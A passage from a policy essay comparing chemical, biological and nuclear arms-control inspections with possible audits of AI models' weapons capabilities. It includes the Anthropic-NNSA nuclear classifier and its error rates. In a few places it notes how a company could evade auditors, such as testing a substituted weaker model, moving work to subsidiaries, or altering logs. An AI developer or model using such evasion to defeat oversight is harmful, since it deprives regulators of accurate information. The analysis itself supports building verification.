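Syria's false declaration was still useful, because it was detailed enough for inspectors to disprove. But they needed documents and insiders to find the weapons, and most of these became available only when the government changed. An AI inspectorate facing a dishonest state would probably have the same problem. It might establish early that a declaration was incomplete, then spend years unable to find the missing model. Syria's bombs were still there when inspectors arrived, whereas a government could erase a model or send copies abroad before then.

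### The same system in an AI company

Several features of chemical inspection would suit AI companies. Governments already have laws, such as Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 and a similar American statute, that oblige private businesses to admit OPCW inspectors. National officials accompany the inspectors, which gives the company some protection against attempts to find trade secrets. Because inspections are routine, a visit implies no accusation. Random selection would also help with the many university groups and small firms that train biological design tools, since each would know it could be inspected.

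An AI treaty would replace the chemical schedules with a list of dangerous capabilities. The strictest category might cover models trained specifically to design weapons, which no company has a good reason to own. Another could cover specialised biology and chemistry tools, and a third general-purpose frontier models, which, like Schedule 3 chemicals, are hazardous but commercially important. As the tests of Claude showed, auditors can't determine whether a model gives significant help to a novice nearly as clearly as a chemist can determine whether a drum contains VX. The list would also need frequent changes, whereas OPCW members did not add a chemical to the schedules until 2019, more than twenty years after the treaty came into force.

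Declarations would be easier to copy. A company could report each model's training compute, the kinds of data it used, the results of weapons-related tests and the protections in place. Sofi proposes requiring AI companies to submit such test results to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. Sofi also argues that companies give chemical attacks much less systematic attention than pandemics, and a compulsory form could make them report on both. But an annual form would be too slow. The convention gives governments until 90 days after the end of the year to update their lists of other production facilities, so a plant that started up in January might not appear for almost 15 months. By then, an AI company might have replaced its model several times. Companies would instead have to file a declaration before each release and after every important update.

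Instead of a chemical sample, auditors could take away a set of test scores, which is similar to limiting an analysis to scheduled chemicals. They would need to confirm that they were testing the model customers use, since a company could substitute a weaker one. They could do this by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file is altered. Matching hashes would show that the tested weights are the same as those on the company's public servers. Auditors would have to check the filters and instructions around the model separately.

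An inspector could not learn what the chips in a data centre, the obvious equivalent of the plant, were being used for by walking through it. The development records would be more useful, including the code, the training logs and the list of people with access to the weights. Managed access is harder at an AI company. The flame-retardant company could hide its catalyst recipe because it had no bearing on whether the site contained a nerve agent, but an AI company's training data may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence.

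Chemical inspections also rely on measuring quantities, which doesn't work for a model's weights. The treaty can ignore small amounts of many chemicals because a useful weapon needs more, and inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out. But one copy of the weights is enough to use the model, and making another uses up no material that an inspector could measure.

The notice periods would also be a problem for inspections of AI companies. Five days is probably too short to convert a large chemical plant and remove every trace of what it made before. In Syria, samples taken in 2025 still contained signs of nerve agents. An AI company, however, can switch models in minutes, and the main traces are in logs that it controls. Inspectors would therefore need logs that the company could not secretly alter, and the logging would have to start long before anyone announced a visit.

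### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW has followed AI for longer than most arms-control bodies. Its scientific advisers discussed uses of AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017. In October 2024, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the convention, which drew 190 participants from 46 member states. A working group of 15 experts spent 2025 studying the subject, held one of its meetings in Shanghai, and produced OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains 16 recommendations.

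The group found that AI is already changing chemistry by predicting how toxic a molecule is and planning how to make it. It was particularly interested in automated laboratories, some of which run experiments for customers who send instructions online. These laboratories reduce the need for hands-on skill, so some of the usual signs of a weapons programme may become less reliable. Most are still in advanced research centres, but the equipment is becoming easier to buy. The group wants the OPCW to monitor these laboratories and study how people use them. The OPCW's experience would be useful because an automated laboratory still has equipment and chemicals that an inspector can examine.

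The advisers suggest warning signs of misuse that include unusual patterns of questions on chemistry platforms, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and work on toxic chemicals without a legitimate context. A company can notice most of these much more easily than a government can, so the list would be more useful if AI companies received it too.

Many of the other recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. Software would digitise and translate declarations, extract the important figures and look for inconsistencies, and experts would check the results. The advisers also want the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers. It would need them if it ever had to audit AI models, but keeping them would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that OPCW staff can generally stay for only seven years, so the organisation already loses expertise.

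The advisers want the OPCW to explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents and identify new ways of making them, including from uncontrolled ingredients. This could help inspectors recognise threats that are not on the schedules. But anyone who stole the results could use them to avoid inspection, so the OPCW would have to protect them at least as carefully as any company's trade secrets.

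None of the 16 recommendations would require AI companies to declare their models or admit inspectors. When the Director-General presented the report to the Executive Council in March 2026, the full Scientific Advisory Board still had to formally adopt it, and he then had to endorse it.

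## The failed attempt to inspect biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has nearly as many members as the chemical treaty but has never had inspectors. When governments negotiated it around 1970, the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory. Western governments saw little military use for biological weapons, so they thought a ban without checks carried little risk. Governments have since tried and failed twice to add inspections, first among three countries and then among all the members. Talks on a more modest attempt entered their last scheduled week on 7 December 2026.

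### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the BWC's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official text and have a special responsibility for it. In 1973, a year after the BWC opened for signature, Soviet officials set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that researched, developed and produced biological weapons. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) is the best account of how other governments found out. David Kelly was a British government microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed.

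In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments did not organise a joint response. By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence agencies had gathered a lot of worrying information, but their leaders did not give it their full attention until Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late 1989. President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Bush told Congress in a February 1991 report, quoted by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme since the 1930s and was still violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

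The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention ever since it took effect in 1975, and the other members could do little about it until an insider defected. The ban on AI-made biological weapons that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council would have the same weakness if governments adopted it without verification. A secret project on a computer would be even harder to notice than a factory that leaks anthrax.

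### American and British teams in Russia

Gorbachev invited the Americans and British to visit. The governments spent months negotiating the terms, including the visitors' vaccinations, and the Soviets used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had described. At Obolensk, officials kept the team out of the plague laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine rules. At another institute, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

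After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States, Britain and Russia formalized the arrangement in a joint statement of September 1992, published in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). It allowed visitors to go to any non-military biological site in Russia "at any time" and to take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. The United States and Britain would then open their own sites on the same basis, and a working group would discuss visits to military ones.

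| Date | Visitors | Sites | What the visitors saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Test chambers and research that the hosts could not credibly explain |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Three American sites from the old weapons programme and a company that supplied military vaccines | Remains of the programme that the United States gave up in 1969 |
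| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk | Hardened production buildings and space for weapons-filling lines at several sites |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and a government animal-disease centre | Derelict equipment from the 1940s at one Pfizer site |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool | No prohibited work |

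The visitors got much less access than the statement had promised. Rules agreed in May 1993 limited sampling and recording and introduced managed access. Each round covered only four sites, so the two sides argued over what counted as a site. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. Russia insisted on the legal boundary between them, and would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. An AI company could limit inspections in the same way by moving a project to a subsidiary or a rented data centre.

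### Russian visitors at Pfizer

The visits to American companies caused the most lasting trouble. Pfizer had 48 hours' notice and was so worried about its secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene personally before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits probably did not harm Pfizer's business, and he praised the company's professionalism. But the news alarmed the whole American drug industry, and Kelly believed the industry's reaction contributed to the US decision to reject inspections in 2001.

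Evans Medical had a much easier time. Russia suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had only packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. Advisers from two British ministries helped the company handle the Russians' requests, and it showed that it had never done prohibited work. Kelly was a government adviser himself, so his account may be slightly flattering. Still, it suggests that a company with nothing to hide can get through an inspection if officials prepare it well.

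The inspections mostly surprised the wrong side. The private American companies were inspected with almost no notice, while Russia's government institutes had plenty of practice at preparing for visitors. The same could happen if American and Chinese inspectors visited each other's AI developers, because a state-run laboratory can keep a cover story ready for years.

### What the visits proved and why they stopped

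The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites and provided good evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty between 1975 and 1991. The buildings and equipment made little sense for the work the hosts described. But the teams never found what Kelly calls a "smoking gun", and they could not tell whether Russia had stopped.

Most of the useful evidence depended on knowing what to look for. A second defector, Kantajan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and helped host the early visits. He later confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors. Without the two defectors, the teams would have had to judge each explanation mostly on how plausible it sounded. AI auditors relying on a company's own account of its models would have the same difficulty, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers.

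After seeing derelict American bunkers and production lines in 1991, the Soviet side also used the visits to accuse the United States of keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly thinks that accepting return visits weakened the exercise because it drew attention away from the country under suspicion, but he concedes that the process might not have continued without them.

The talks broke down over military sites, which Russia never opened. New rules also limited visits to two days and required both sides to agree on each visit's objectives. The United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes, but Russia's account of October 1994 fell well short of what they expected. Other business with Russia seemed more urgent and more likely to succeed. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state about the matter but got no reply.

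Russia's account is different. A defence official quoted by TASS, the state news agency, emphasises the American drug companies' angry reaction and calls the threat to their business a pretext. The companies did react angrily, but that does not explain why Russia kept its own military laboratories closed.

### The protocol of 1995 to 2001

Meanwhile, all the members of the BWC were negotiating a more permanent arrangement. Their mandate called for measures that would cover "all relevant facilities and activities" while being "as non-intrusive as possible" (Dando and Whitby, 2025). It is hard to see how anyone could have fully satisfied both demands. By the spring of 2001, after more than six years of talks, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

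Under this protocol, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes (research on protection against biological attack) and certain other facilities, such as those working with listed pathogens. International staff would have made routine "transparency visits" to a random sample of the declared sites, and could have asked for another visit if a declaration was unclear. If one member accused another of a violation, investigators could have gone to the site of a suspicious outbreak or to a particular facility. Supporters hoped that these measures together would make a government less confident that it could hide a weapons programme, though nobody expected any one of them to catch every cheat.

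On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states backed Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support it "even with changes". According to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), other governments knew that Washington disliked the text, but few had expected it to reject the whole approach to the negotiations as well.

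The protocol might have failed anyway. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of the treaty's clause on peaceful cooperation, describes fierce disputes over export controls. Some developing countries saw the controls as discriminatory, and a few governments wanted to abolish all restrictions on trade between members in biological materials and equipment. The United States and its allies would have found that very hard to accept.

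### The American objections

Mahley's main argument was that inspections would not work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant to the treaty, and their number and location kept changing (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, whereas the ingredients of chemical weapons require recognisable plants, which are few enough for inspectors to visit regularly. The protocol would therefore have covered an almost random selection of biological facilities, and visitors would have seen only a random sample of those. Most visits would also have taken place in countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat.

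His next objection was that declarations could reveal gaps in US biodefence. The United States had the largest declared programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose. Mahley saw no good compromise, because narrow declarations would let a cheat hide work at a site it did not have to declare, while full ones would expose too much.

He also worried that inspections could harm companies. A competitor might learn something valuable from a factory's total capacity or the arrangement of its equipment. A company that used its right to conceal things from inspectors might look guilty, and a false accusation could damage its business before anyone disproved it.

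*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, a 2001 paper by the British academics Pearson, Dando and Sims, calls these arguments illogical and says that several of Mahley's concerns had no basis in the text. Its most useful argument is that a protocol did not have to work alone, because export controls, intelligence, medical defences and the threat of punishment would still exist, and inspections would strengthen them. The paper also questions whether the United States had tried very hard to improve the text. The United States had submitted 16 of the more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. That shows limited effort, but it does not make Mahley's objections wrong.

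The evidence on commercial secrets favours the defenders of inspection. Evans Medical coped well, and Kelly doubted that Pfizer lost anything. Several governments, including Britain's, ran practice inspections at drug and vaccine plants in the 1990s and reported that the hosts could protect their secrets. But a friendly exercise is an easier test than a visit from a rival, and the Pfizer case shows that a company's fears can damage an agreement even if they are exaggerated.

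Biodefence is harder to judge. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times reported that American biodefence research was testing the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to other BWC members. Mahley's worry about exposure was evidently sincere, but secret research of this kind would also make other governments suspicious, and they had no agreed way to check it.

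Mahley was probably right that routine visits would seldom uncover a hidden programme. The teams in Russia had detailed information from defectors and still could not reach a firm conclusion about what was happening there. Kelly himself doubted that any existing procedure could show whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. But those restricted visits produced evidence that governments would not otherwise have had. Mahley judged the protocol against a standard of near-certainty, although the real alternative was to have no inspections.

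### From the collapse to the working group of 2022

The United States proposed other measures in November 2001, including voluntary ways to clear up suspicions and UN investigations of suspicious outbreaks. These would not have covered facilities. That December, less than two hours before a three-week conference was due to end, the United States also demanded that members formally close down the negotiating group. Rissanen reports dismay in every regional group, and the conference adjourned for almost a year. The American delegation had itself accused other countries of cheating. Rissanen argues that this strengthened the case for inspections, because inspections would have given members a fair way to test such accusations.

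Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally binding measures". According to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024), one reason was that Russia accused the United States and Ukraine that year of biological weapons activity. The group also covers six other subjects, including scientific developments, national laws and help for members that suffer an attack.

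After slow early progress, the group ran out of time in December 2025 with about half of its draft report agreed (CBW Events 2025). By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the remaining disputes are among the hardest, and members can go back on the agreed passages if they do not accept the whole report.

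The group works by consensus, so any one government can block agreement. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections. Members also disagree about sanctions and export controls, much as they did in the 1990s. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes a split over verification between members who want every measure to be legally binding and those who would accept some non-binding ones. In August the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the draft.

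The draft would set up another group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification, but even if members adopted all of it, there would be no inspectors. In a United Nations transcript, the facilitator of the talks explains a compromise under which the group would cover prohibited activities, agents and toxins, and equipment and means of delivery. These categories come from Article I of the treaty. An AI model is not a toxin or a delivery system, so members who wanted to discuss AI audits would have to argue that such audits help detect prohibited activities.

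The last session runs from 7 to 11 December. In a video message on the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance and that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process might "implode" without an agreement. Some delegates are starting to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

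### President Trump's "AI verification system"

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

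Trump proposed using AI to check whether states comply with the treaty. Software might, for example, compare a government's declarations with its scientific papers and equipment purchases, and flag discrepancies. This would not test whether an AI company's model could help someone make a weapon, and a country could adopt the system without letting anyone examine its AI developers.

The administration has provided very little detail. It submitted no working paper on the idea to the working group's December 2025 session. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, then gave a lunchtime talk during the members' annual meeting in Geneva. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a blogger who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that DiNanno listed several uses for AI, such as helping governments fill in their declarations and screening DNA orders. He mentioned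 verification only in the last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to ensure that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question. The daily CBW Events reports on the August 2026 session mention no American proposal for such a system.

AI could still help inspectors, who have far more published material to read than in 2001. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, notes that open-source evidence and microbial forensics (tracing a microbe to its origin) offer opportunities that earlier negotiators lacked. But software cannot determine the purpose of a laboratory's work if the same equipment and experiments serve both medicine and weapons. Governments would also have to trust whoever built the software. Russia and China would presumably want to examine an American system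 before accepting accusations based on it, so Trump's idea might eventually require an audit of the AI itself.

Fluegel thinks supporters of the treaty should worry less about its technical weaknesses and take advantage of the president's interest. One suggestion is to offer American AI tools to poorer members, which might please both them and the US government. That seems like sensible diplomacy, but it would not bring an audit of AI companies much closer.

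### Adding AI audits to the BWC

Governments that want such audits could add them to the BWC instead of negotiating a new treaty. The BWC already has 189 members and covers weapons designed with AI. NTI sees the difficulty of proving hostile intent as the BWC's main weakness, and its INTENT Framework proposes looking for signs of technical risk, poor oversight by managers, negligence and secrecy. Audits could help find these signs, since an auditor can find out whether a developer ignored a worrying test result.

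A formal amendment would take effect once a majority of members had accepted it, which currently means 95 countries, and would bind only the countries that accepted it. A separate protocol would likewise bind only the countries that joined. Either could therefore come into force without the United States or China, and would then give auditors no access to the leading companies.

A quicker option is to add AI to members' annual declarations about their laboratories and vaccine plants. Each government could report which weapons-related tests its AI developers carry out and who checks the results. These declarations are politically but not legally binding, and Rissanen quotes a British government paper that attributes their limited success to this. A government could leave out its AI testing, as the United States apparently did with some of its biodefence work.

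*Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, favours building up checks gradually. It points out that bodies such as the World Health Organization can provide expert information about a suspicious event without ruling on whether anyone broke the Biological Weapons Convention. National AI safety institutes could similarly report what a model can do and leave accusations to governments. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (UNIDIR, November 2026), Khotcholava argues that new measures under the convention must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel.

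The scientific advisory body proposed in the working group's draft would be a useful place to start. It would report to members every year and could set up temporary groups of independent experts. One of these groups could draft common tests for AI models used in biology, which auditors would need to compare companies in different countries. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) welcomes the progress on this body but warns that new mechanisms will matter only if members provide the money, expertise and political support to use them.

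Mahley's objections apply unevenly to AI. The number of sites is much less of a problem for frontier models, because only a few companies train them and inspectors could visit every company. It is just as serious for biological design tools, which have far more developers. The risk to commercial secrets is greater than it was at Pfizer, since an auditor may need to read the training data and code. According to Fluegel, some experts increasingly doubt that anyone can truly verify compliance with the BWC, because so much biology is dual-use. Auditing AI models would not remove that problem.

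Auditing AI laboratories under the BWC would also carry over the treaty's old disputes. Countries that object to export controls on biological equipment could ask for access to advanced chips and models in return for accepting audits, and the United States would be very reluctant to agree. The BWC also covers only biological weapons and toxins, while a general-purpose model can answer questions about chemistry and nuclear physics too. Governments would need another agreement for those subjects, or would have to instruct auditors to ignore chemical and nuclear risks.

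Timing may be the biggest drawback. The working group's chairman has warned that measures not ready for the 2027 review conference may have to wait for the next one, in 2032. If members began negotiating a protocol in 2027 and moved at the pace of the earlier talks, they would need until about 2034 to get as far as those talks had by July 2001.

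## Nuclear inspection and the protection of weapons secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the kind of inspectorate that the Biological Weapons Convention has never had, and OpenAI's co-founders had it in mind when they proposed an international authority in 2023. According to the IAEA, it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and reached conclusions about 175 of them. Nuclear Engineering International reported that this work involved more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. But the IAEA mainly checks material, whereas an AI model provides knowledge. Much of the knowledge that matters for nuclear weapons is secret, so anyone auditing a model for help with bomb design would have trouble even asking it the necessary questions.

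### Counting uranium and plutonium

A plant's opening stock of nuclear material, plus whatever arrives, minus whatever leaves, should equal its closing stock. The government reports these figures, and inspectors compare them with the plant's own books, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples. At plants that handle powder or liquid, the figures never match exactly, because every measurement has some error and a little material sticks in the pipes. The IAEA must therefore judge whether a gap is too large to have an innocent explanation.

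Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container, and a camera records whether anyone has moved fuel out of a storage pond. If both are in order, inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

The IAEA also needs to know how much missing material matters and how soon it must detect the loss. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For each material, it estimates a conversion time, the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into weapon components. Its timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should be able to detect diversion, meaning theft by the state.

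| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other pure forms | 1 month |
| High enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

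These figures are partly conventions. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for metal, so a state that diverted metal just after one inspection could finish weapon components before the next. But with the goals in place, everyone can tell when an inspection is late.

In a recent example, the IAEA stopped inspecting in Iran when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and soon withdrew its staff for their safety. It estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. About 42 kg of uranium at that level contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity, so Iran had just over ten. Inspectors should have checked this stock every month, but by November they had not seen it for five months. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the material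 at the bombed sites. The agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had announced the day before the attack.

The MIRI draft treaty could create the same problem because it would let a country bomb another's data centre as a last resort. Bombing might destroy the chips, but inspectors would then have little chance of finding out whether somebody had already copied the model.

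### What Iraq had hidden

Until 1991 the IAEA mainly inspected nuclear material that governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding anything missing. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers to search the country. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work at Tuwaitha in buildings that routine inspections had not covered.

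The best evidence about Iraq's weapons design was on paper. In September 1991 inspectors found design documents in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards trapped them in a car park for four days to get the papers back. Under ordinary safeguards, the team would not have had the right to search those offices.

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of how to verify that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers. The rest needed states' consent, so in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model text for states to accept. A state that accepts the protocol must report on many more activities, from uranium mining to making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site can ask to see any building there on two hours' notice. Access to other places usually requires 24 hours' notice. Inspectors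 can also wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material, which are very hard to clean away. The host may use managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone make a weapon.

The IAEA can conclude that all the nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use only if the country has an Additional Protocol in force. Otherwise, the agency can draw that conclusion only about the material the government declared. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran, which had been applying it provisionally, stopped in February 2021.

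The IAEA also changed its rules so that states must describe a new plant as soon as they decide to build it, instead of about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. An AI treaty could similarly require a developer to report a training run when it reserves the chips, rather than when the model is nearly ready for release.

### Design work that uses no nuclear material

Neither ordinary safeguards nor the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA much authority over weapons design. The protocol covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment and reactors, even if no nuclear material is present. Its definition of that research leaves out weapons design and excludes theoretical and basic science. Inspectors would have no routine right to look for physicists who simulated a bomb on a computer without nuclear material, or for requests to a chatbot for help with the simulation.

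Section T of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran banned the country from developing or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. Two years later the IAEA's director-general, Yukiya Amano, said that the agency's tools for verifying Section T were limited because Iran had not promised any declarations or access for it. Russia argued that verifying it was not the IAEA's job. A ban on AI-assisted weapons design would be similarly hard to verify unless it specified what inspectors could see.

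Safeguards can work without covering weapon design because the IAEA assumes that a state has already solved the design problem. Its conversion times, which estimate how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components, assume that the state has already made and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. AI that solved the whole design problem would therefore not shorten those estimates.

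There is some evidence for this assumption. In the 1960s the US weapons laboratory at Livermore hired three young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. In under three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Getting the uranium or plutonium is much harder than designing the bomb, so a chatbot that helps a terrorist group with nuclear design is probably less dangerous than one that helps it with biology.

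An AI model that helps with enrichment could undermine the controls on material that safeguards depend on. This help would be far more useful to a government that wants its own bomb than to a terrorist group, because an enrichment plant takes years of work and a lot of money. The Additional Protocol would require the government to report its enrichment research, but it would not let inspectors visit the AI company, perhaps in another country, whose model had answered the engineers' questions.

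### Are AI chips like uranium?

Many plans for AI inspection treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. The two have a lot in common, including few suppliers and large sites that are hard to hide. Daley points out that an agreement could require such sites to hand over logs of how they used their chips. Chips are easier to count than some nuclear material because each one is a separate object, whereas inspectors may have to estimate how much uranium powder is left in a pipe.

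The comparison between uranium and chips is much weaker when inspectors have to decide what the chips are for. Uranium's enrichment level roughly indicates how close it is to weapons use, but chips have no equivalent measure. The same chips can train a weather model one month and a weapons model the next.

A state has to move or process uranium to misuse it, and seals and cameras can reveal both. A chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, so a seal on the rack would show only that nobody had removed the chip. Inspectors would also need a trustworthy record of the chip's calculations. Daley suggests hardware that uses cryptography to prove how a chip has been used without exposing the training method, though it would face the same risk of tampering as other security features inside chips.

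The amount of plutonium defined as a "significant quantity" stays the same from year to year, whereas compute thresholds would have to keep falling. Because model weights are easy to copy, inspectors could learn little about who has a finished model by counting chips. They could use chip counts to choose which sites to visit, but someone would still have to test a model to find out whether it can help design a nuclear weapon.

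### Questions that only cleared people can write

Questions that test whether an AI model can design nuclear weapons can give away secrets by showing which problems a designer has to solve. Only people with security clearances can write these questions or grade the answers, and most AI company staff don't have a clearance. In contrast, any qualified virologist can write and grade questions for a test of biological weapons capability.

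The NPT's ban on helping other states make nuclear weapons also creates a problem for an international auditor. Shea reasons in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the ban must also apply to passing secrets to the IAEA, because its staff come from many countries without such weapons. The United States could not simply give an IAEA team its test questions for weapons-design capability. It would not want to show them to China either, although China already has nuclear weapons.

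A company can avoid the problem by using only public information, as OpenAI did when it tested its o1 model in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that this limited what it could assess about weapons development.

Anthropic instead turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

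After a year of testing, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, they did this without exchanging secrets. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company. Anthropic used the list to build the filter, then tested it on hundreds of invented prompts based on NNSA examples, so that NNSA never had to read users' real conversations. NNSA checked whether the filter had labeled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic improved it.

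The filter caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts concerned weapons, whereas almost none do in real use. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the filter wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. A test with so few harmless prompts could easily have missed an error rate that low. When Anthropic used the filter on real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations together identified them as harmless.

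Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so Anthropic's nuclear filter is pointless if Claude has never seen nuclear secrets. That is a fair objection to treating the filter as proof of safety. But the Livermore physicists designed a weapon without seeing any secrets. A model might also work something out from public physics, and only people who know the secrets can tell whether it has.

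Outsiders have very little information. Anthropic's account gives accuracy figures for the filter but no findings from the year of testing that preceded it. The table of contents of Anthropic's September 2026 system card has headings for chemical and biological, autonomy, and cyber tests, but none for nuclear tests. Secrecy could explain this, but other governments have no way to check.

The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and its government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Energy Department said it was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute over military contracts had therefore put nuclear safety testing in doubt. A treaty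 that relied on national laboratories to test models would need to protect that work from such disputes.

### Measuring plutonium without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar secrecy problem. In 1996 the IAEA, Russia and the United States began the Trilateral Initiative to verify plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons (IAEA, 2001). Some of this material was still in weapon parts whose shape and composition were secret. The United States had put 12 tonnes of nuclear material under voluntary safeguards in 1993 but could withdraw it at any time, whereas the new system was meant to be permanent.

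The experts first looked for a suitable instrument that could not pick up anything secret. They found none, so they decided to make sensitive measurements behind an information barrier. Detectors examine a closed container, and a computer in a shielded box compares the readings with limits that are not secret. Inspectors see only whether the container has passed or failed.

For plutonium, the box would check whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. It would not check whether the object had ever been part of a warhead. Shea explains that the negotiators considered including that check but chose the easier goal, because identifying warheads would have put far more secrets at risk.

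The host needed to know that the box would not leak secrets, and the inspectors needed to know that nobody had rigged it to show a pass every time. One way to satisfy both is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The inspectors can also test the box on samples that are not secret, although these may be quite different from the secret items.

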